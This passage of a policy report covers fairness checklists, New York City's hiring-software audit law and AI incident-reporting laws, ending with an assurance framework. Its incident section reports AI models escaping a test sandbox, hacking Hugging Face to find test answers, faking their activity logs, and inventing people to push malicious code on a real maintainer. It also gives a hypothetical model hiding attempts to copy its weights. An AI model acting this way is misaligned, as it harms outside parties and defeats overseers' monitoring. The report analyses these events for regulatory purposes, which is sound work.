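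Later research on surgical checklists, including *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, has found mixed results. A British study of 965 orthopaedic operations found that complications fell from 8.5% to 7.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In an American study of 6,935 operations, infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but deaths and most other kinds of infection did not change significantly.

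### What carries over to AI

The lessons about people probably carry over best to AI teams. Madaio and colleagues cite research in which, after hospitals introduced checklists, nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns and surgeons were more likely to listen. Participants in their own study described a similar fear of speaking up. A formal pause, a local leader and support from management would plausibly help an AI team.

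The size of the benefit from surgical checklists doesn't carry over to AI. Surgeons already knew that antibiotics given at the right time prevent infections, so the checklist only had to ensure that they gave them on time. AI teams have few remedies as reliable. A team that discovers its model treats young applicants unfairly may have to choose between collecting more data, accepting lower accuracy and dropping the product, and no checklist can determine which is best.

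Results are also much harder to measure in AI. Hospitals perform similar operations thousands of times and usually learn within weeks whether a patient had complications. Suppose 11% of a company's AI products had a serious fairness problem and a checklist reduced this to 7%, the same fall as in the WHO trial's complication rate. A company that launched 20 products a year could expect about two with a serious problem without the checklist and one or two with it. The company would need many years to tell this improvement from luck, even if everyone agreed on what counted as a serious problem.

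Madaio and colleagues consider structural engineering the better model for AI checklists, but they note that few researchers have studied whether its checklists work, and that those who have typically relied on simulations. A simulation might be a good way to test an AI checklist, though. Researchers could plant several known problems in the plans and data for an invented product, give the checklist to half of a large group of teams, and count how many each team found.

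### The box-ticking objection

The most common objection to checklists is that people will tick the boxes without thinking. Participants in the 2020 study raised it too. One recalled colleagues who wrongly believed their software was secure because they had completed a security checklist. Another feared that highly procedural methods lead to a procedural understanding of fairness. RAIUK (2025), a British research programme on responsible AI, warns that the growing number of toolkits could create an industry of "superficial compliance", in which organisations claim to be responsible without changing much. It adds that evidence is lacking on how people use these toolkits and which ones work.

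Box-ticking wastes time, but a more serious risk is that managers and customers take a completed checklist as proof that a product is fair and stop looking for faults.

Defenders reply that a checklist works when it is part of a team's normal process, someone has the authority to stop the project, and people have time to answer properly. Experience with making software accessible to people with disabilities supports this. One participant said that teams at first released products that failed accessibility checks, but now "definitely block shipping" when they find problems.

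Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, looked at how realistic these conditions are. They interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations, three of whom had already used the Microsoft list, and asked them to adapt it to their own work.

Fitting the checklist into existing processes involved compromises. One participant wanted to add fairness to the privacy review because colleagues were tired of reviews, but fairness could then become an afterthought. Others wanted to put the items into their project management software, but such software suits tasks that a team finishes once, and fairness needs checking again whenever the model or its users change. Teams that build on a large existing model face another difficulty, because a different company has already made many of the choices that the checklist's early stages cover.

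A bigger problem was unclear authority. At 16 points in the checklist, Madaio has the team consider abandoning development, cancelling the launch or withdrawing the system if it can't fix a problem, but none of these items specifies who decides. Participants generally expected a product or project manager to adapt the list, but they didn't know who should judge whether an answer was good enough. One wanted an adviser with the training to review the answers and the power to hold a project back. Most thought nobody in their organisation had enough expertise for this role.

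Teams are also short of time. A participant in the 2020 study said "I get paid to go fast" and explained that competitors released updates every week. Some checklist items take more work than they appear to. A participant in the later study loved the prompt about who gains and loses power, but expected colleagues to ask what they were supposed to do about it.

When teams do make time, the discussion can be useful. A data science manager who used Deon, a different checklist, described meetings at the start of health projects to discuss whether a model should include race or gender. When the question came up again later, the team could refer to what it had agreed. The manager also warned that such lists are for people "engaging in good faith" and can't make an unwilling company take part.

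The defenders' reply is convincing as advice but makes checklists harder to evaluate. A company that gives its staff time, expertise and the power to stop a launch would probably find many fairness problems without a checklist. If checklists succeed only in such companies, researchers need to compare those companies with equally well-run ones that don't use a checklist. Interviews with 13 people can't provide that comparison, though they show which conditions teams find hardest to meet.

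Language models make box-ticking easier. Of the AI documentation formats published between 2018 and 2023, Arnold and colleagues found that people had to complete 78% by hand and that only 7% were largely automatic. As with model cards, a language model can now draft plausible answers to the whole Microsoft list in minutes. This might be reasonable for an item that someone can check against the project's files, such as whether the team has documented its dataset, but it would defeat the purpose of an item meant to make people talk to each other. One participant in the 2024 study thought checklists mainly raised awareness among the people who decide what a project will cover. Those people don't gain that awareness if a language model writes the answers for them.

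A team could instead have the model check for gaps and contradictions before a meeting. It might flag that the loan vendor promised to test applicants under 25 separately but recorded no results for them. The team would still have to explain the omission and decide whether to delay the launch.

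## New York City's published audits of hiring software

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers that screen job applicants with software to have an independent auditor test it for sex and race bias every year and to post a summary of the results online. Employers therefore have less freedom than a team that uses a fairness checklist, which can set its own target and keep its answers private. The city began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) calls it the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. The test is an audit in the narrow sense, because the auditor applies a set formula to a finished tool and doesn't have to examine how the vendor built it.

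### Which hiring tools the law covers

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools". These use statistics or machine learning to produce a score, category, ranking or recommendation, and they "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement about whom to hire or promote. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defines that phrase narrowly. An employer must do at least one of the following:

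- rely on the software's output alone
- give the output more weight than any other criterion
- use the output to overrule conclusions from other evidence, including a person's decision

If an employer ranks applicants by a total in which a score from résumé software counts for 40% and an interview and a written test count for 30% each, the law covers the software. If the employer cuts the résumé score's weight to 30% and raises the other two to 35% each, the law no longer covers the software, although a low résumé score can still keep someone from getting the job. The law firm Proskauer likewise advises that the law probably covers a tool only if its output is the most significant factor or the only one.

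The law applies at every stage of screening for jobs tied to an office in the city. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), it doesn't apply to software that searches for people to invite to apply, because those people haven't yet applied for a specific job.

### How the auditor calculates an impact ratio

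The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If 200 women and 200 men apply and the tool advances 60 women and 100 men, the rates are 30% and 50%. The impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 50, or 0.6, which is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer can publish that ratio and keep using the tool, as long as it complies with other laws against discrimination.

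The auditor calculates ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The city's rules include a worked example for a tool that scores "culture fit". The ratio for women is 0.82, but for Asian women it is 0.33, because 25% of them score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men. The example includes only 12 Asian women, so two more high scorers would raise their ratio to 0.56. Because ratios for small groups are unstable, an auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must publish its size and its selection or scoring rate.

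Using the median can hide the most important difference, which is who scores high enough to be interviewed. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio is 1, even if the employer interviews only the top ten applicants and all ten are men. The ratio also does not account for whether applicants were qualified, whereas the figures for the loan model compared only people who would have repaid. The auditor does not have to test for age bias either. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, reached its first settlement over bias in hiring software, in a case about a system that rejected older applicants.

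Several employers that use the same tool can share one audit based on their combined data, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. This gives the auditor larger groups but can hide a problem at one employer. Suppose the employer with the ratio of 0.6 joins nine others, each of which advances 90 of 200 women and 100 of 200 men. Together, the ten employers advance 870 of 2,000 women (43.5%) and 1,000 of 2,000 men (50%), so the shared audit shows a ratio of 0.87.

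The rules also largely leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). The city doesn't approve auditors, though it bars anyone who helped build, sell or use the tool, or who works for or has a financial interest in the employer or vendor. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe building software to automate these audits. They say lawmakers elsewhere should reconsider the data requirements, the choice of demographic groups and the impact ratio itself, among other things.

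### The posted summary and the notice

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit that gives its date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their rates and impact ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. The summary must appear clearly and conspicuously in the employment section of the employer's website, or behind a labelled link there, and stay up for six months after the employer last uses the tool.

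Employers must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool on them. The notice must state which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess, and how to ask for a different selection process or an accommodation. A general notice on the employer's website is enough. Applicants can ask for a different process, but Local Law 144 doesn't oblige the employer to provide one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) therefore overstates the law when it describes a right to "opt out".

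An employer that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

### What 155 students found

Few audits appeared at first. In September 2023, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, reported finding the published results of only five companies.

Wright and colleagues organised a much larger search that autumn. They asked 155 Cornell University students to act like job seekers and look for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students spent up to 30 minutes per employer checking its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. The researchers then checked the documents and emailed the employers to ask about any they had missed.

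| | Employers | Audits found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both an audit and a notice. Students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and often ran out of time. They also had trouble recognising what they found, since large employers publish many similar documents, such as diversity reports and privacy notices. Only 31% of the documents they recorded as possible audits were the audits the law requires.

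The sample consisted mainly of employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so the count may not represent restaurants or warehouses. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. The difficulty of the search is still informative, because real applicants have less training than these students and probably less patience.

### Why a missing audit doesn't prove a violation

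The 18 audits came from about 5% of the employers, but the other 95% didn't necessarily break the law. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, and outsiders can't see how much weight a company gives to a score. The public can therefore count the employers that have complied but can't tell whether the others were required to, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". They list seven possible explanations for a missing document. The right-hand column applies the law's requirements to each.

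| Possible explanation | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't use such a tool | No |
| It uses one but hasn't heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses a covered tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to limit legal risk | Yes, if it uses a covered tool |
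| It sends notices by post or email | No, but it must still post the audit summary |
| It has posted the documents where few people will find them | Possibly, because the rules require a conspicuous place |

Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that, in its opinion, the law didn't cover its tool.

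The 18 employers had posted 13 different reports containing 386 impact ratios, only nine of which were below 0.8. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024). Auditors told them that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Selective posting is therefore a likely reason for the high ratios, and combined data could also have raised some of them.

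### What the Comptroller's auditors found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the companies' hiring-software audits, the independence of the auditors who did them, the data and methods, and public posting.

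The comparison is strong evidence that DCWP's checks were weak. DCWP staff hadn't followed the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. But the comparison doesn't show how many employers break the law, because the 17 violations are unconfirmed and one company could account for several. The 32 companies also came from lists of employers that had already posted audits, so neither review covered the much larger group that had posted nothing.

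DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but the complaint system worked badly. 75% of the auditors' test calls to 311, the city's information line, never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. DCWP's 2023 guide also asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, which someone who received no notice would be unlikely to know. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers are complying.

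DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources for broader enforcement. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including those to handle complaints better and review audits more thoroughly. It refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that it allows proactive enforcement. The law's text supports the auditors, since it lets the city go to court to correct any violation without requiring a complaint first.

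### Enforcement in 2026

DCWP's argument about resources is weaker now. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased the department's budget and staff and that it has a new research and analytics division. Sam Levine, its commissioner since early 2026, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before DCWP contacts them. However, the department is also pursuing hidden fees, personalised prices and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, so it will have to divide its attention between these and hiring software.

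The basic requirements appear unchanged. In August 2026, DCWP's web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* still described the original duties and said that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and automated hiring tools affect employees. In September, the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) called for further safeguards on AI.

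### Why employers and vendors post so little

Many employers post nothing because they don't use a covered tool. Others use one but may fear lawsuits. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.6 gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim, and no federal rule protects employers that disclose such results. A fine of $1,500 a day adds up to $547,500 a year, but a lawsuit could cost much more, so a lawyer might advise an employer to keep a bad audit private and risk the fine.

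The federal part of this risk may be shrinking. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking the legal protection against practices that disadvantage a group without good reason. Burrows considers this protection one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated hiring. Weaker federal enforcement would give employers less reason to hide a low ratio, but also less reason to fix it. Private lawsuits and the city's human rights law would remain.

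Vendors have no duty to post anything, because the law applies only to employers and employment agencies. Yet vendors train and maintain most of these tools, and an employer's auditor often can't examine the underlying software or training data. Vendors can reasonably argue, though, that their customers decide how to use a score. Some vendors publish results voluntarily. An early search by Wright and colleagues found five audits from vendors and 14 from employers.

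Critics think the law itself is the main problem. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, from the consumer group that helped with the student search, describes the law as falling short of its goals, and Groves and colleagues conclude that it has failed to create an effective auditing regime. The employers' fear of lawsuits supports this criticism because it shows that the law gives employers with the worst results a reason not to disclose them, though that doesn't excuse withholding a required audit.

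### What a posted audit lets people do

Job applicants can do little with a posted audit. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the 13 reports explained enough to guide an applicant's decision. A woman who understood that her group's ratio was 0.6 could choose not to apply, or could ask for a different process, but the employer could refuse. She also wouldn't know whether a human reviewer would treat her more fairly, because employers don't have to publish the same figures for decisions made without software.

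Employers can do more, such as compare vendors, ask for their own results separately from the combined data, change a cut-off or stop using a tool. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help by making employers measure and discuss what their software does. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. Whether this reduced discrimination depends on how its recruiters choose candidates.

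DCWP can check a posted audit for missing figures, an out-of-date test or an auditor with a conflict of interest, as the Comptroller's auditors did, but it can't use posted audits to find employers that should have posted one and didn't. Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any system that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer gives it, and that employers file their audits in a standard format in one public collection. The wider definition would help most, because employers could no longer avoid an audit by lowering the weight they give a system from 40% to 30%. The city could also require every large employer to declare whether it uses such a system. DCWP could then check a sample of the employers that answered no.

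## Legal duties to report AI safety incidents

Laws on AI incidents leave the company that built a model to decide whether an event meets the legal definition of an incident. If the company decides that it doesn't, the authorities may never hear about the event. New York City's hiring law similarly leaves each employer to decide whether it has anything to disclose.

California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" since January 1, 2026. Two events in summer 2026 showed how little this duty covers. OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and hacked another company, and California officials say the law didn't require a report. A Claude model attacked a real software project during a British government test, and the law almost certainly didn't require a report of that either.

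### How a report travels under SB 53

The steps below follow the text of the law as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). In a hypothetical case, a developer uses a frontier model internally to write software. On March 1, staff discover that the model has been falsifying its activity logs to hide attempts to copy its own weights.

1. *The developer decides whether the incident qualifies.* This one probably does. The law covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.
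2. *The developer files a report within 15 days of the discovery*, here by March 16. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.
3. *The report goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).* It gives the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer can amend it later.
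4. *Cal OES reviews the report.* It may pass it to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The law doesn't require it to investigate, reply or warn other developers.
5. *The public learns almost nothing about the individual case.* Reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must write an annual summary for the Legislature and the Governor, with anonymised and combined information.

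Members of the public can also file reports, though Cal OES may choose not to review them. Large developers must separately send Cal OES summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The state might therefore hear about the falsified logs even if the developer decided they weren't a critical safety incident, but these summaries are confidential too.

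A developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million, but only if its annual revenue is above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no penalty if they fail to do so.

Employees who assess or manage these risks can also take evidence of a catastrophic danger or a violation to the state's attorney general, and the law protects them from retaliation. This part of the law defines an incident slightly more broadly, to include incidents involving models below the frontier threshold and cases where stolen or altered weights lead to property damage but no injuries.

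### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Other governments have chosen different deadlines and triggers.

| Law | When the duty starts | What triggers it | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Cal OES, or another suitable authority in an emergency |
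| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2, 2025 | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | Usually 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the most disruptive incidents | The authority in the country where it happened |

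The dates for Article 73 are later than the EU first planned. An amendment that came into force on July 27, 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, a category that includes software for hiring and for scoring loan applicants. Until those rules apply, Article 73 has little practical effect.

New York's shorter deadline would help the authorities respond to an ongoing attack. It won't extend reporting to events outside the definition, and because New York now largely follows California's wording, the two states will probably miss many of the same events.

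Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two state laws as a measure on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor who could read a company's internal incident log might find events that the company should have reported but didn't. Cal OES and the New York office can't find such events by waiting for reports.

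The EU's definition of a serious incident covers more kinds of harm. Under the AI Act, it is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a hiring tool unlawfully rejected women, that could therefore qualify, even though nobody was physically hurt. Companies can follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the Act, and its signatories also commit to reporting serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

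### The British test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced models can do, including how well they hack. In July 2026, it gave seven models a challenge on simulated networks and ran it 122 times. It left internet access on so that the models could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Both were common practice in such tests.

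According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the test systems on July 28 and ended every run within an hour. They found that models had taken 19 separate actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions in a single run. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), though most of the actions were part of one sustained effort.

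In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI investigated and found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

The conditions of the test explain part of this behaviour. AISI had not told the models to stay off the internet or to leave real people alone, and in some runs an error made the challenge appear impossible to solve without going beyond the task. But Mythos 5 sometimes behaved the same way when it had everything it needed. AISI was unsure at first whether the model had identified its targets as real. In October, it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, and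 the model attacked just as often.

### Whether SB 53 covered the event

AISI had no duty to report under SB 53 because it doesn't develop frontier models. Anthropic would have had that duty only if Mythos 5 was trained with enough computing power to count as a frontier model. For models below that threshold, the law encourages reports but doesn't require them.

Even if Mythos 5 is above the line, the event doesn't seem to fit any of the four kinds of critical safety incident.

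| Kind of incident in SB 53 | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury | No | The event didn't involve the weights, and nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No | AISI found no harm |
| Loss of control of a model causes death or injury | No | Nobody was hurt, whether or not anyone had lost control |
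| A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Almost certainly not | The model deceived outsiders, not Anthropic |

The entry on catastrophic risk uses the same threshold as SB 53's rules on reports for new models, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The event was an attack carried out by a model without human oversight, which is a type of conduct the law lists, but it did no damage.

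The deception category is the only one that doesn't require harm. Mythos 5 plainly used deception, and Anthropic later called its conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether a model would invent people to manipulate a stranger, so the exception for tests probably doesn't apply. The event could also be evidence of greater catastrophic risk, though lawyers could argue about how much. But the law requires deception "against the frontier developer", and Mythos 5 aimed its deception at a software maintainer and was caught by AISI's monitoring.

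If the maintainer had accepted the code and it had cost companies $10 million, the law would probably still not have covered the event, because the damage would have been a hundredth of the catastrophic threshold and nobody would have been physically hurt.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI incident is a harder case. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how OpenAI's models found a previously unknown flaw in the only service connecting their test environment to the outside. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. The campaign involved more than 17,000 automated actions.

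A Cal OES official said at an August 10 hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The categories that depend on injury clearly don't apply. The deception category might, because the agents also faked parts of their own activity logs inside OpenAI's systems. That looks much more like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring than anything Mythos 5 did in the British test.

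The law excludes only tests "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was measuring hacking skill, not whether its models would falsify logs, so the exclusion is narrower than KQED suggests when it reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. The stronger argument against requiring a report is that the episode may not have shown a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The official spoke before the outside investigators METR and Redwood Research published their findings in late August, but Cal OES doesn't appear to have changed its view since. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

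### Voluntary disclosures, public databases and user reports

No law required anyone to report these events, and people learned about them because someone chose to publish them. If the event had qualified under SB 53 and Anthropic had learned of it on July 28, Anthropic would have had until August 12 to send a confidential report to one state office. AISI's voluntary account was public by August 4, a week after the discovery, and was far more detailed than that report would have had to be.

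Companies don't always disclose incidents voluntarily. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI had said that its models were responsible, so OpenAI would have found it hard to stay silent once it knew. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own soon afterwards. According to Mission Local, Reuters later tied OpenAI to a May attack on a German website, which OpenAI hadn't disclosed. Companies are under even less pressure to disclose incidents that have no outside victim.

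A company also decides how much outsiders can examine. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research to events between June 26 and July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had responded. Anthropic gave METR broader access to review Anthropic's incidents, including transcripts from outside the incident period, and allowed employees to share confidential information. Readers would learn more from an investigation with broader access, but no law in force in California requires either kind.

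Public databases include only incidents that someone has already made public. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, collects mostly news reports submitted by volunteers, and its editors group reports about the same event. The OECD's monitor searches the news automatically. Developers can use both to check whether a type of failure has happened before, and both include harms that SB 53 does not cover, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice. A rise in their totals may only mean that journalists are writing more about AI.

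User reports can reveal problems that a developer hasn't noticed, but the person affected often doesn't know what caused them. The maintainer in the British case could see suspicious code and pushy strangers, but had no obvious way to tell that the strangers were a model taking a government test. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page where anyone can file a report, links to the full text of the law but doesn't explain what counts as a critical safety incident. People who file must explain why the incident qualifies, which is easy for a lawyer at an AI company but beyond most victims.

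### How to judge a reporting channel

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and sets out seven design choices: the system's goal, who sends and receives reports, which types of incident count, whether harm must already have happened, how authorities enforce the duty to report, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives.

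Potential reporters need to know that the channel exists. SB 53 does fairly well at informing developers and their risk staff, since employers must tell those staff about their rights, but it probably does badly for everyone else. New York City's hiring law shows the risk of relying on complaints from the public, since most of the auditors' test calls never reached the responsible department.

The reporting threshold must also be low enough to cover the events that matter, and California's is too high. Safety investigators in other industries learn a great deal from near misses, because the same mistake may cause a disaster the next time. Pilots and air traffic controllers, for example, send NASA roughly 100,000 confidential reports a year, most of them about events that hurt nobody. According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, amendments to SB 53 limited some kinds of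 reportable incident to those that caused actual harm. As a result, the state can require a report when a model injures someone, but usually not when its attempt to do so fails.

The computing threshold causes a similar problem. According to a CalMatters transcript of the August hearing, Kyla Guru of Anthropic suggested that lawmakers consider lowering the threshold because one of the models in the company's incidents was not a frontier model. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, said that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

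Lower thresholds could produce too many reports. Models under test often try things their developers didn't intend, and if every attempt required a report, Cal OES could receive thousands that contained nothing useful. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and decide how to sort it. One workable rule would require a report whenever a model acts without permission against a real person or organisation, whether or not it succeeds. Developers could combine related actions in one report, so the 19 actions in the British test might have needed only a few reports.

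A reporting channel is also useful only if it receives enough reports and someone acts on them. AISI's own response is a good standard for acting on a report. It worked with GitHub, which hosted the software project, to remove what the model had left behind and notify the users the model had contacted. It also began to restrict internet access during hacking tests and monitor the tests as they run. Under SB 53, Cal OES could review and file a report without doing anything comparable, and other developers might not find out in time to check their own systems.

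Lawmakers may raise these requirements. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development. Leathley's (2026) *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* reports that, at another hearing in October, Bauer-Kahan promised a comprehensive package of bills for the next session.

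### What a low number of reports would mean

California had published no count of incident reports by early December 2026, and the first official summary isn't due before January 1, 2027. The count may well be zero or close to it, but that would be weak evidence either that frontier AI is safe or that companies are breaking the law.

Cal OES can count an incident only if it meets the definition and the developer notices and reports it. The same number of reports can therefore result from very different numbers of incidents. If four qualifying incidents occurred in a year and developers noticed and reported them all, Cal OES would receive four reports. It would also receive four if 40 occurred, developers noticed half of them, and they reported a fifth of those they noticed.

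A second source of information can help tell these situations apart. Suppose journalists and researchers independently identify ten qualifying incidents, and only two of them are among the four that Cal OES has on file. Developers have then reported a fifth of the incidents known to outsiders. If they reported all incidents at that rate, there were about 20 in total (4 × 10 ÷ 2). Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations from two catches. For AI incidents, the estimate would probably be too low, because developers are more likely to report an incident that is already in the news.

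Only the state could make this calculation, since outsiders can't see the confidential reports. It also wouldn't work for 2026, because none of the incidents that became public that summer clearly met the definition. A count of zero could therefore mean full compliance, even though models hacked at least one company that year.

Changes in the count can also be misleading. If the count rises from zero to 30 after lawmakers widen the definition, AI may not have become more dangerous. A rise after Cal OES explained the rules better would be a good sign, because it would mean more people were using the channel.

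Cal OES could make its January summary much easier to interpret, without identifying any company, by stating how many reports came from developers and how many from the public, how many it rejected for not meeting the definition, and what it did about the rest. Many rejected reports would suggest that people know about the channel but that the threshold is too high. If there were no reports, Cal OES could ask each large developer to confirm in writing that it had looked for qualifying incidents and found none.

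## A third-party assurance process tried on two real systems

In third-party assurance, outsiders question the people behind an AI system, inspect their records and form their own opinion, rather than waiting for the developer to report a problem. Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, designed a process for this and tried it on a tool that tags business documents in a large private firm and one that helps a public agency allocate housing. The trials uncovered real problems, but they don't show that the process finds more than a good interviewer would without it.

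### Five requirements and four parts

The researchers set five requirements for the process, each in response to a weakness they saw in existing tools:

1. It should examine both how people built the system and what came out of their work.
2. It should cover every lifecycle stage and everyone involved, from leaders to the people the system affects.
3. It should give the assurer clear instructions.
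4. It should lead to concrete recommendations.
5. It should have evidence that it is usable and effective, which about two-thirds of the tools in the team's earlier review lacked.

To meet these requirements, they wrote four documents.

| Part | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility matrix | A grid of six roles and the lifecycle stages | Shows whom to question most closely about each stage |
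| Interview protocol | Questions for each role and stage | Reveals how people made their decisions |
| Maturity matrix | 41 subjects, each scored from 1 to 4 for process and again for outcomes | Turns the findings into ratings |
| Report template | Standard wording, a summary grid and space for recommendations | Gives the organisation the assurer's opinion |

The assurer bases the process scores on interviews, and the outcome scores on the project's data, code, models and documents. The template, *AI Assurance Report*, is free to download. It requires assurers to be independent of the organisation. This is stricter than the paper's definition of "third-party", which excludes only the team that designs, develops and deploys the system.

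### One stage from interview to report

Suppose an assurer examines the value proposition, the earliest lifecycle stage, in the bank's plan to use the invented loan model.

The assurer starts by filling in the responsibility matrix, which Kim and colleagues publish with empty cells because duties differ between projects. At this bank, the head of lending decides whether to adopt a model, a product manager defines the problem, and loan officers give advice because they will use the scores.

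Everyone answers some general questions, such as who should own the key decisions at this stage. Leaders also answer specific ones, including "What are some non-AI alternatives that you considered?" The head of lending replies that the bank compared the model only with its loan officers. The assurer then turns to the matching row of the maturity matrix, shortened here.

| Level | Process | Outcome |
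|---|---|---|
| 1, lagging | The team considered neither present practice nor simpler alternatives | No reason to think AI would beat present practice |
| 2, basic | It considered present practice as a baseline | Some reason to think AI would beat present practice |
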